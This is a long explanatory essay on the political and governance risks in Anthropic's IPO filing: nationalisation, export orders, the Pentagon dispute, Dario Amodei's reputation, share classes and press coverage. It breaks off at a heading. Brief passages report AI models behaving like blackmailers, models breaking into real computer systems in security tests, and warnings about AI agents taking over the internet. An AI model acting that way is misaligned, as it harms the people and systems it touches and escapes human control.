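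Porcaro argues that the government might not need to buy all of Anthropic. In his example, a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each. Seizing every share would cost $200 million, but seizing 51% would give the government control for $102 million. At Anthropic, control is even more separate from value. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board through its Class T stock. The co-founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Neither class has any claim on Anthropic's profits or assets. If the government seized both, it would control the company, and Porcaro thinks it might owe far less than $1.4 trillion. Ordinary shareholders would keep their shares and might find it hard to prove what they had lost, particularly since a public benefit corporation doesn't have to maximise their returns.

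Porcaro accepts that courts might distrust such a novel step and that engineers could leave. The government would also need legal authority for the seizure, however cheap the shares were, and ordinary shareholders would have a stronger claim if officials then ran the company in a way that destroyed its value. Nationalisation seems much less likely than another export order, but it could cause a far larger loss.

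A negotiated stake is easier to imagine than a seizure. In August 2025 the Trump administration acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants already awarded but not yet paid. The deal diluted existing shareholders and did not require a court to approve a seizure.

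## The risk of being singled out for political positions

Any AI company could face an export order or an antitrust case, but Anthropic warned investors that its statements about AI might lead to such actions against it and not its rivals.

In its S-1 warning about "political backlash", Anthropic wrote that "particular governmental bodies" might target it through investigations, enforcement, licensing restrictions and "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*). Stanciuc reports that the warning also lists worse treatment in government contracts, and points out that the filing never names Trump.

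*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the company says it has taken part in politics, "including through contributions, advocacy, or support of political organizations", and will probably continue to do so. Shareholders who would prefer it to stay out of politics will have little say, since the co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust will control the company.

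Anthropic also told investors that the rules it campaigns for, if adopted, "could increase our compliance burdens" and slow its growth relative to competitors.

### Criticism, backlash, regulation and selective enforcement

In a February post, Trump called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company" and ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Without the order, the insult would have given investors little reason to worry.

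Backlash begins when people act on their dislike, for example by cancelling subscriptions or fighting a new data centre, and it can happen without officials being involved. Gizmodo noted that SpaceX warned its investors of "user or advertiser backlash" over images that its chatbot Grok might create.

Strict regulation burdens every company in the same position. In September 2025 the administration announced a $100,000 fee on certain petitions for H-1B visas, which let US employers hire skilled foreign workers. A federal judge later blocked the fee. Rahman reports that the government approved 219 H-1B workers for Anthropic between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years. The fee for all of them would have cost Anthropic about $22 million, or roughly three hours of its third-quarter revenue, and the largest technology companies would have owed far more.

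Selective enforcement means applying a rule to one company and not to others in the same position. The classic American case is *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). San Francisco required a permit to run a laundry in a wooden building, and its supervisors refused about 200 Chinese owners while approving nearly all of the 80 or so other applicants. The Supreme Court held that enforcing a neutral law so unequally violated the Constitution. A modern equivalent would be immigration officials auditing Anthropic's visa petitions while approving identical ones from OpenAI. That appears to be only a fear so far, because Anthropic's IPO filing identifies no completed visa action, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026).

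A new cost would hurt Anthropic's shareholders more if competitors didn't share it. If every AI company had to pay for a new audit, they could all raise prices a little, but if only Anthropic had to pay, its customers could go elsewhere. Anthropic could also suffer badly if it alone lost some of its best researchers, because it earns so much with so few people. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose about 371% in a year. The company separately warned that immigration policy in general could make hiring harder.

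The argument that Anthropic faces this special risk has four premises:

1. Anthropic takes public positions that officials dislike.
2. Those officials have power over it.
3. They use that power because of the positions.
4. They spare rivals in the same situation.

If only the first two are true, Anthropic has powerful opponents, as many large companies do. Anthropic can show that it is being singled out for its views only if the other two are also true.

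### What the administration dislikes

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Anthropic opposed the plan, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The company then endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols. It also wants tight limits on selling advanced chips to China, but Trump loosened those limits in December 2025. According to PBS News, Amodei argued in an essay a few weeks before the S-1 came out for slowing the development of the most advanced models.

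The administration believes that the United States is in a race with China and that fifty sets of state rules would slow the country down. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state legislation that he said was hurting startups.

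Regulatory capture happens when a company gets the government to write rules that suit it. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $5 million a year. That is half the revenue of a startup with $10 million in annual sales, but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic could sincerely believe in the law and still gain from it.

Sacks denied that the government was targeting Anthropic. He pointed out that it had approved Claude for federal agencies and said the company had chosen to present itself as the administration's foe. A Semafor columnist partly agreed, reporting in June that some officials took Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs as "stoking fear over the technology". The columnist thought the conflict was unnecessary because Anthropic wants economic growth as much as the administration does and had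 made their differences look bigger than they were.

Anthropic replied a week after Sacks's post with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Amodei wrote that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He argued that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. Anthropic preferred a single federal standard, he said, and had supported California's law only because Congress was too slow. He also listed areas where Anthropic agreed with Trump, including energy supply and most of the president's AI Action Plan. He answered the charge that Claude leaned left by citing a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which had found an earlier Claude model less biased than most competitors'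 models.

The exemption is a good answer to the charge about startups, at least for SB 53. In the $5 million example, a company with $10 million in sales would pay nothing. The exemption is a weaker answer to the broader charge of capture, because Anthropic was already publishing the kind of safety policies SB 53 requires, so complying costs it less than it costs companies that were not.

Lansing makes a similar criticism from the opposite political direction, arguing that Anthropic wants regulation on its own terms. Lansing says the company opposed SB 1047, a stronger California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and endorsed the weaker SB 53. "Opposed" is a little unfair, because Amodei wrote after SB 1047 was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Lansing also cites a Politico report from October that Anthropic was quietly offering members of Congress its own bill,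 which would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people.

The argument over a slowdown is similar. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Supporters can say that a company that stops alone gives the lead to someone less careful, while critics can say that Anthropic is asking the government to restrain its competitors. Anthropic would act much the same in public either way, so its behaviour can't show which account is true. But it can be singled out even if the critics are wrong, because officials only have to dislike what it says, and they plainly have.

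### Political spending

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic also announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, lead the group, and its first advertisements backed two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Pete Ricketts, which fits poorly with the label "Radical Left". In April Anthropic registered AnthroPAC, a political action committee that collects voluntary donations from employees, each limited by law to $5,000 a year.

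The other side has more money. The super PAC Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025 to support lighter, national regulation. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's largest backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump.

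The $20 million is trivial for Anthropic, at less than three hours of third-quarter revenue. The political damage could be larger, because a donation to a campaign group gives opponents a reason to treat the company as a political player. Public First Action also does not have to name its donors, so investors who want to add up Anthropic's gifts depend largely on what the company chooses to announce.

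### Power over the company

Officials have the power to hurt Anthropic, and they needed no new law for the designation or the June export order. Immigration officials could do less visible damage by taking longer to process Anthropic's applications.

But these powers are divided among several officials, and the people most hostile to Anthropic hold less dangerous ones. Hegseth and Michael control military purchasing, a tiny part of the company's business, while Lutnick's department runs export controls, which can affect nearly all of it. The president can direct both departments, so a great deal depends on Trump's attitude.

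### Whether the positions caused the actions

Judge Lin's finding of retaliation, which relied heavily on officials' own words, is the best evidence that they singled out Anthropic for its political positions. The ban also came only 15 days after Anthropic's gift to Public First Action, although the contract dispute had begun months earlier.

Earlier events suggest that officials were not punishing Anthropic for its views on regulation, or at least did not start soon after it voiced them. The Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws on 1 July 2025, after Amodei had campaigned publicly against it. Two weeks later the Pentagon awarded Anthropic its two-year agreement, and in August the General Services Administration arranged to offer Claude across the government for $1.

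The Washington appeals panel treated Anthropic's refusal of a contract term as the cause of the designation. The June export order followed a specific report about Fable 5's safeguards, and Lutnick lifted the order even though Anthropic had not retracted any of its opinions.

"Positions" can therefore mean Anthropic's insistence on limits to military use or its advocacy for AI regulation. The insistence on limits certainly led to the designation, whether or not retaliation for Anthropic's public statements also played a part. There is much less evidence that advocacy alone has ever led to official action, yet Anthropic mostly describes advocacy in this risk factor. The distinction matters for predicting what comes next, because a company can avoid a contract dispute by conceding or not bidding, but if officials punish opinions, every speech by an executive carries some risk.

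### Whether rivals are spared

Anthropic is the only American company the government has publicly designated a supply-chain risk, according to Rahman. Three other AI companies received Pentagon contracts of the same size in July 2025, and none of them suffered anything similar.

OpenAI is the most telling comparison. Hours after Hegseth's announcement in February, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had agreed to supply models for classified work under terms that prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. These terms sound much like the two limits for which the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic. But OpenAI had accepted the "any lawful use" term and relied on existing law and its own technical safeguards to maintain the limits. A claim of selective enforcement requires a rival in the same position, and OpenAI's position differed on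 the one point in dispute.

The export order looks more like a case of Anthropic being singled out. If Anthropic was right that competing models could find the same software flaws, Lutnick restricted one company for an ability that several had. But the government had apparently received a warning about only Anthropic's safeguards, and it asked another developer that month to limit its next release.

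In other areas, the government has acted against other technology companies too. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI. In immigration, some companies seem to have been treated worse than Anthropic. Rahman reports that the administration suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several others from the programme that certifies jobs for many employment-based green cards. Rahman does not name Anthropic among them.

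Anthropic suggests a reason for unequal treatment that has nothing to do with politics. In a passage that Lansing quotes, the company says regulators have already used its disclosures "as the basis for heightened scrutiny or more stringent requirements", compared with what "less transparent competitors" face. Anthropic gives investigators more to work with by publishing its models' failures, and an official could treat it more harshly for that reason alone.

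The government has singled Anthropic out at least twice, in February and in June. It is doubtful that rivals were in the same position at the time of the designation, and unresolved whether they were at the time of the export order.

### Easing and hostility since June

Relations have changed quickly and not always in one direction. In mid-June, while the export order was in force, Hegseth wrote that his department had removed Anthropic from its building "forever". According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Claude.

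Within days Trump sounded quite different. He had met Amodei at the G7 summit, and in an Axios interview published on 19 June he said Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*). He also said he might have seen the company as a threat the week before but no longer did (Reuters, 2026, *Trump tells Axios he no longer views Anthropic as national security threat*). This was good news for Anthropic, but his view had changed within a week and could change again.

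On 2 September Lutnick told Axios that Anthropic was "back on the right side" and added "we trust Anthropic". *Lutnick* (Curi, 2026) called this a remarkable turnaround. The next day Michael replied on X that Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk for the Pentagon and the defence industry (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*).

Lutnick and Michael could both be right. Lin's ruling had left one of the two designations in force, so Michael was describing the legal position as well as his own view. Lutnick's remark probably matters more to shareholders, because his department has the power that could cost Anthropic the most. But he was only speaking in an interview, and he made no commitment about future models. Trump later attacked Amodei on Truth Social, during the autumn run-up to the filing.

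The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is firmer evidence that tensions are easing. (The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence".) According to Lansing, Amodei attended the summit and had a private dinner with Trump beforehand, where they reportedly discussed regulation.

Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

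The Accord weakens the case that Anthropic is an outcast, since Anthropic has the same commitments and deadlines as its competitors. It also brings the administration closer to what Anthropic had been asking for. The company says in its S-1 that it had proposed working with the government and other developers on safety standards. If the standards work, they may also make unequal treatment easier to prove. If auditors found the same fault at two companies and the government punished only one, the punished company would have the comparison it needs to show selective enforcement.

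Still, the commitments are voluntary, and they do not cancel the Pentagon's designation or limit Lutnick's power to issue another export order. They also create a new risk of conflict with the White House, because officials could single out a company for punishment if it misses a deadline.

### The midterm elections

Bonifacic (2026) argued in *Anthropic's Political Problem Will Get Worse Before It Gets Better* that the company was right to worry about its regulatory future. The piece came out the day after the S-1 and a week before the congressional elections of 3 November. The elections had changed little for Anthropic by early December, since the new Congress does not sit until January.

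Even then its direct effect will be limited. The president's order, the designation and the export controls all came from the executive branch. A sympathetic committee chair could make officials explain in public why they had treated Anthropic differently. Congress could also narrow the supply-chain law through the annual defence bill, though Trump could veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. In June Semafor's columnist suggested that Anthropic might be thriving as a public company while Trump served out a "potentially lame-duck term". But a president who can't get laws through Congress may rely more on the powers that have hurt Anthropic so far.

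A political shift to the left would not necessarily help shareholders either. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, has proposed that the government take a 50% stake in AI companies, according to a video summary published with *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026). The proposal would treat Anthropic and OpenAI alike, but it would cost Anthropic's shareholders far more than a delayed visa application would.

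## Dario Amodei's reputation as a risk to investors

Much of what officials dislike about Anthropic is what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says. He wrote the essays and gave the interviews they object to, and he publicly refused the Pentagon's contract term. Nolan lists Amodei's reputation among the five threats that stood out most in the S-1, along with human extinction and the Pentagon.

Anthropic's much-quoted sentence about criticism from influential politicians covers all the company's leaders. In that sentence, Stanciuc reports, Anthropic attributed the criticism to its "public positions, stated values, policy advocacy, or statements by our executives". The company also warned that it might fail to keep key staff, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Associated Press).

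### Three ways to lose money over a chief executive

Amodei might leave, fall ill or die, a danger investors call key-person risk. He might say something that offends an official or frightens a customer. Other people might also attack him, fairly or not, until buyers decide that dealing with Anthropic isn't worth the trouble.

Semafor's parody prospectus combined these risks in September: "Key man risk: We have one and he is not popular." Shareholders can't reduce all three at once. Replacing Amodei would stop his statements from causing trouble and deprive his critics of a target, but the company would lose its key executive.

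It is hard to judge from outside how much Anthropic depends on Amodei. In *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, a profile for The Information, Weinberg credits his leadership style with guiding the company's rise. Few of the people close to Anthropic whom Weinberg interviewed could name anyone who influences Amodei much, apart from his sister Daniela, their five other co-founders and his wife, Camilla Clark. Because so few people hold power, the departure of any of them would be serious. But six co-founders would remain if Amodei left, and Daniela Amodei, who is already the company's president and chairs its board, would be the obvious successor unless she left with him.

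### Warnings about jobs and extinction

Amodei made his prediction about entry-level jobs in May 2025, when he also said AI could push unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. Nolan reports that he has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. According to Ortutay, he warned in September 2026, with the offering weeks away, that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

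If Amodei's extinction estimate is right, there is at least a one in ten chance that Anthropic's shares will become worthless, but everything else an investor owns would become worthless too, so buying different shares would be no protection. The State of AI made a similar point about securities law, which assumes that the worst outcome is financial. The estimate affects the share price mainly through people's reactions to it. An official may decide that Amodei is scaring the public, or a legislator may decide that nobody should sell a product with that risk without a licence.

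Such estimates also make a prospectus harder to write. The State of AI argued that if Anthropic played down the danger, it would contradict the public statements of Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on making AI systems behave as intended. Hubinger had put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. The same problem applies to Amodei, who as chief executive had to sign the registration statement. Anthropic acknowledged in the S-1 that worry about catastrophic risk exists even "within our organization", which makes the contradiction less stark. Mowshowitz still thinks the company downplayed the danger "quite a lot". A shareholder would struggle to win a lawsuit over this, though, because newspapers had long reported Amodei's estimate.

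Amodei objects to the reputation these warnings have given him. In an interview carried by CMSWire, he said he gets "really angry" when people call him a doomer who wants to slow AI down, because his father died for lack of a cure that could have come a few years sooner. This objection has been harder to make since he began this autumn to call for a slowdown in the most advanced AI.

### The Pentagon dispute and the leaked message

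Amodei's public refusal of the Pentagon's contract term was fairly restrained. The statement of his that most embarrassed Anthropic was a leaked Slack message to staff, in which he attacked OpenAI after it reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. On 5 March, he apologised for the message's tone and reassured customers about the designation in the same statement.

Amodei's public statements probably did Anthropic some harm, since Emil Michael's memo justifying the designation complained about the company's dealings with the press. But that complaint also helped persuade Judge Lin that the government had retaliated. If Amodei had refused quietly, the Pentagon might have designated Anthropic anyway, and the company would have had a weaker case in court.

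### Trump's posts in September

By September Trump was attacking Amodei over his warnings about AI. Semafor reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in the second week of the month and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Public worry about AI rose sharply, and Trump set out to respond to it.

On Monday 14 September, Trump pushed back against calls for AI safety rules for the third time in three days (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He called the danger a hoax, named himself the "Hoax Buster" and asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). Chitwood (2026), in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*, described him as belittling Amodei while rejecting a slowdown. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Slams Anthropic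 CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats*, likewise attributed the attack to Amodei's warnings. In a Truth Social post that month, quoted by Stanciuc, Trump sarcastically called Amodei a "perfect little angel".

Two weeks later, at a White House lunch for about two dozen executives, Trump called Amodei excellent, according to 凤凰网's *化敌为友 特朗普称赞Anthropic CEO“很出色”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. He also called Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, a handsome man, so investors have reason not to give the praise too much weight. The same is true of the September insults, because no new order against Anthropic is known to have followed them.

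### Whether he costs the company more than he brings in

The harshest complaints about Amodei come from anonymous sources. An April opinion column in The Washington Times (2026) repeated a New York Post report that some shareholders thought he "cannot control his emotions". One of them said any normal chief executive would have known the risk of putting the Slack message in writing. The columnist, Jared Whitley, argued that fighting the Pentagon shrank Anthropic's market and that retail investors would pay for it.

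This is weak evidence. The shareholders are anonymous, their words are second-hand, and Whitley plainly dislikes Amodei's politics. Whitley also doubted that Anthropic would become profitable in time to reward new investors, but by the third quarter it was making an adjusted operating profit. But Weinberg separately reported that Amodei's style frustrates some investors, so the discontent is probably real, though nobody knows how many investors share it.

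Semafor's columnist, who thought Anthropic had exaggerated its differences with the government, made a more careful argument in June that also covered Fable 5. The columnist argued that Anthropic had praised its safety testing so heavily at the launch that officials were surprised when somebody got around the safeguards. If so, Anthropic's reputation for caution made an ordinary fault look worse than it would have at another company.

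The columnist also thought that a compromise with the Pentagon "was there for the taking". Michael himself thought in early March that the two sides were close, which gives this some support. But OpenAI had to accept the "any lawful use" term to get its deal, and politer language would not have removed Amodei's objection to that term.

Amodei's defenders can point out that his warnings are part of Anthropic's appeal. The company courts business customers by emphasising its concern for safety, as Ortutay notes, and a bank or hospital may well prefer a supplier whose chief executive talks openly about what could go wrong. His stance also attracts some staff. Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI, but left because the company did not live up to it. Anthropic can therefore lose employees who were drawn by that reputation if they think it has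 fallen short.

Neither side can measure Amodei's effect on the business. Anthropic's revenue more than quadrupled between February and July, while he was quarrelling with the government, so it seems unlikely that he was driving away large numbers of customers, but the growth doesn't show that he was attracting them either. Ortutay reports that Anthropic relies for a large part of its revenue on a small number of customers, including Microsoft and SpaceX. Both sell their own AI models and seem unlikely to buy Claude because they admire Amodei.

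### Critics who think Anthropic is not safe enough

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI's largest dangers, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web described it in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers complained that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that in February 2026 the company had dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally if the danger grew too great. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

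The S-1 supports the factual part of the first complaint. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's core business plan is to use its models to help build better ones, and the company told investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed to do so. Anthropic's usual defence is that careful developers need to be at the front. Whether the plan makes Anthropic unsafe depends on how much its presence slows or improves other developers, which is disputed even among people who agree on the size of the danger.

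This criticism could do shareholders more lasting damage than Trump's. Customers who chose Claude because Anthropic seemed careful have little reason to leave when the president insults Amodei, and may even feel surer of their choice. But they would have reason to reconsider if respected scientists concluded that Anthropic's safety claims were mostly empty. However, some of the signers want faster AI development, so their signatures are weaker evidence about Anthropic's safety practices than those of the safety researchers.

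### Elon Musk in SpaceX's filing

SpaceX gave investors a comparable warning about Musk in its own S-1. It wrote that the company, Musk and his other businesses "frequently receive an immense amount of media attention", and that what he says and does could help or hurt its business even when it has nothing to do with SpaceX. The warning was mostly about the fame of a man who has several companies and comments on many subjects, whereas the trouble around Amodei comes from his views on Anthropic's own product.

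Musk's record at Tesla shows how expensive this kind of risk can become. In 2018 he tweeted that he had secured funding to take Tesla private. The SEC sued, Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million, and he gave up the chairmanship for at least three years. His politics may have cost Tesla far more. In a 2025 working paper, economists at Yale estimated that Tesla would have sold at least a million more cars in the United States between October 2022 and April 2025 if Musk had not become a partisan figure.

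Anthropic is less exposed than Tesla to losing customers over its chief executive's politics. Other people can see what car someone drives, and Tesla's early buyers leaned heavily towards the party that Musk turned against. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which usually choose a model for its price and performance. However, Amodei's fiercest critics have included officials who can issue export orders, a power that Tesla's customers lacked.

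### Who could replace him

Anthropic's share classes make it nearly impossible for shareholders to replace the chief executive by voting out directors, which shareholders at most companies can do.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, at most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
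| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

Buyers in the offering got Class A shares, and Anthropic told them that they generally could not change the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. By Lichtenberg's share counts, the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the seven with about 2% of Anthropic and the same 50.1% of the votes.

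Dario Amodei controls the Class F share jointly with six other founders, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four of the seven can decide how it votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), so the Amodeis need two allies. If no majority of the founders can agree, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders, and only then could public shareholders decide the result. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The founders may also name ranked successors in confidence, according to Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, so investors may not know who would inherit a founder's vote.

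Even a majority of the ordinary votes would not be enough to remove Amodei, because the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, and those votes elect only a minority of the directors. The trustees could not dismiss him themselves, since the S-1 gives them no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), but they could choose directors who would.

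When Anthropic filed, the Trust had four members and an empty seat. Its chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Since the trustees' job is to protect Anthropic's mission, they would probably act faster on evidence that Amodei had been reckless about safety than on a falling share price or a presidential insult. His critics at the Center for AI Safety may therefore have a better chance of getting him removed than the shareholders who complained to the New York Post.

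Using that power would still be difficult. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls that after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, staff revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to quit, whereas Anthropic's could use their Class E shares to back the founders.

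Nasdaq's rules add little protection because Anthropic counts as a "controlled company", one in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Controlled companies do not need a majority of independent directors or an independent committee to set the chief executive's pay.

Delaware law lets investors in a listed public benefit corporation sue over how directors balance profit against the public purpose, if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's size, $2 million is a very low threshold. But the law protects directors who make an informed, disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgement would approve of it. Keeping a chief executive whose company has grown this fast would easily qualify for that protection.

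Founder control has not usually been bad for shareholders in technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Part of the gap may be because only the founders of very promising companies can insist on keeping control. An individual company can also do much worse than the average.

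Investors' remaining option is to sell their shares. If enough did, the price would fall, and Anthropic would find it more expensive to raise money and to pay its staff in shares. Eric Ries, who has advised Amodei on governance, told Weinberg that the need for chips and data centres gives investors "tremendous power because you have to keep them happy". Investors don't have much of that power yet, because the company still has most of the money it has raised. But if revenue doesn't grow fast enough to cover its computing commitments, Amodei will have to ask them for more money.

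## How news outlets reported the disclosures

Anthropic's S-1 is about 240,000 words long, so most people who have heard about the company's political risks did so through news stories. Each reporter picked out a few sentences, and some phrases in the headlines, such as "Trump backlash", were not Anthropic's wording.

### The weeks before publication

The earliest report, by CNBC in August, was about public attitudes toward AI companies. Unnamed sources told CNBC about meetings in San Francisco where Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, took questions from possible investors. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* relayed CNBC's claim that the prospectus would discuss those attitudes.

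Reuters reported on the dispute with the government on 2 October, after seeing the unpublished prospectus. It treated the dispute as a commercial problem, in which officials' view of Anthropic might affect its customers. Deccan Chronicle ran a fuller copy of the story, which put the warning in proportion by noting that companies routinely warn about policy changes and that government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. Business Standard's shorter copy omits both facts. International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026), published the same day, rightly for investors gave more weight to the small share of revenue and stressed that the warning went beyond federal contracts.

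Reuters' main quotation begins "The company may experience", whereas the sentences that Politico and Axios later quoted use "our" and "us". Companies usually write risk factors in the first person and the notes to their accounts in the third, so Reuters may have been quoting the notes. If so, Anthropic thought the dispute important enough to mention in its accounts as well as its risk section.

### Monday 26 October

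Axios published *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) at 9:52 a.m., less than four hours after the SEC's filing system opened at 6 a.m. in Washington. Axios counted 69,800 words in the risk factors, which would take more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. Unless Axios had an advance copy, nobody there could have read the whole section at that speed before the story ran. Reporters can divide up a document or search it, but the rush helps explain why several stories used the same few sentences.

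Mills's story covered the dangers of AI and Anthropic's spending, including models that had behaved like blackmailers, four models that had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and $750 billion in computing commitments. It did not mention Trump or the Pentagon. Axios also published a story by Maria Curi that morning about Anthropic's conflict with the government. In the lines that Political Wire reproduced at 11:30, Curi reported that Anthropic was telling investors it might remain "a target of the Trump administration".

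Politico also wrote about political targeting and quoted the sentence about criticism from "influential political figures". The Next Web's story, published at 12:48, linked to the S-1 but credited its two main quotations to Politico and Axios, so the three stories are not three independent readings of the filing.

Outlets with a more general audience emphasized different subjects. PBS News put Amodei's warning about existential risk in its headline. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, left the "conflict with the Trump administration" out of its headline but mentioned it in the summary underneath.

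Fortune published its story at 3:10 p.m. Nolan chose five threats, starting with models that go rogue and including the Pentagon dispute, possible nationalisation and Amodei's reputation. The list shows the filing's range better than either Axios story, but it puts very different risks side by side and gives readers little help in judging which ones should affect what they pay for a share. Nolan quoted Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. The Pentagon's designation, by contrast, had already happened, and Anthropic's revenue had more than quadrupled since.

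### Later readings

On 27 October, Bonifacic argued in Engadget that Anthropic's political problem would get worse before it got better, whereas Anthropic itself warned only that trouble might come.

Mowshowitz published a close reading on 28 October. His ten main takeaways cover subjects such as the founders' control, the plan to use AI to build better AI, and the cost of computing, but none concerns Trump or the Pentagon. He wrote the list for people "already familiar with Anthropic", who had been reading about the Pentagon for eight months, so he may have left it out only because the S-1 contained little about it that was new to them. He covered political risks further down, in sections with titles such as "We're Too Safety".

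Mills wrote in Axios that no company in modern history had gone to "such existential extremes" in a filing, while Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. Both can be right, because Mills was comparing the filing with ordinary prospectuses, where any mention of human extinction would be extreme, and Mowshowitz was comparing its few cautious sentences with Amodei's own estimate of the danger.

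The word count is inconclusive. Axios compared Anthropic's 69,800 words with the 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. But Meta went public in 2012, and Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and has little reason to discuss human extinction, used 50,400. Much of the difference from Meta probably reflects how much longer prospectuses have become since then.

| Date | Report | Words taken from the filing | What the reporter or outlet added |
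|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October | Reuters, in Business Standard | "material revenue losses" | Emphasis on commercial customers and partners |
| 26 October | Axios (Curi), in Political Wire | "disproportionately or selectively targeted" | The Trump administration as the likely source |
| 26 October | Axios (Mills) | "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | A comparison of length with other technology filings |
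| 26 October | Politico, in Stanciuc | "influential political figures" | Trump's September post about Amodei |
| 26 October | Fortune (Nolan) | "significant reputational harm" | A choice of five threats, and Trump's name |
| 28 October | Mowshowitz | Passages from across the filing | The judgement that Anthropic downplayed the danger |

### Does the filing name Trump?

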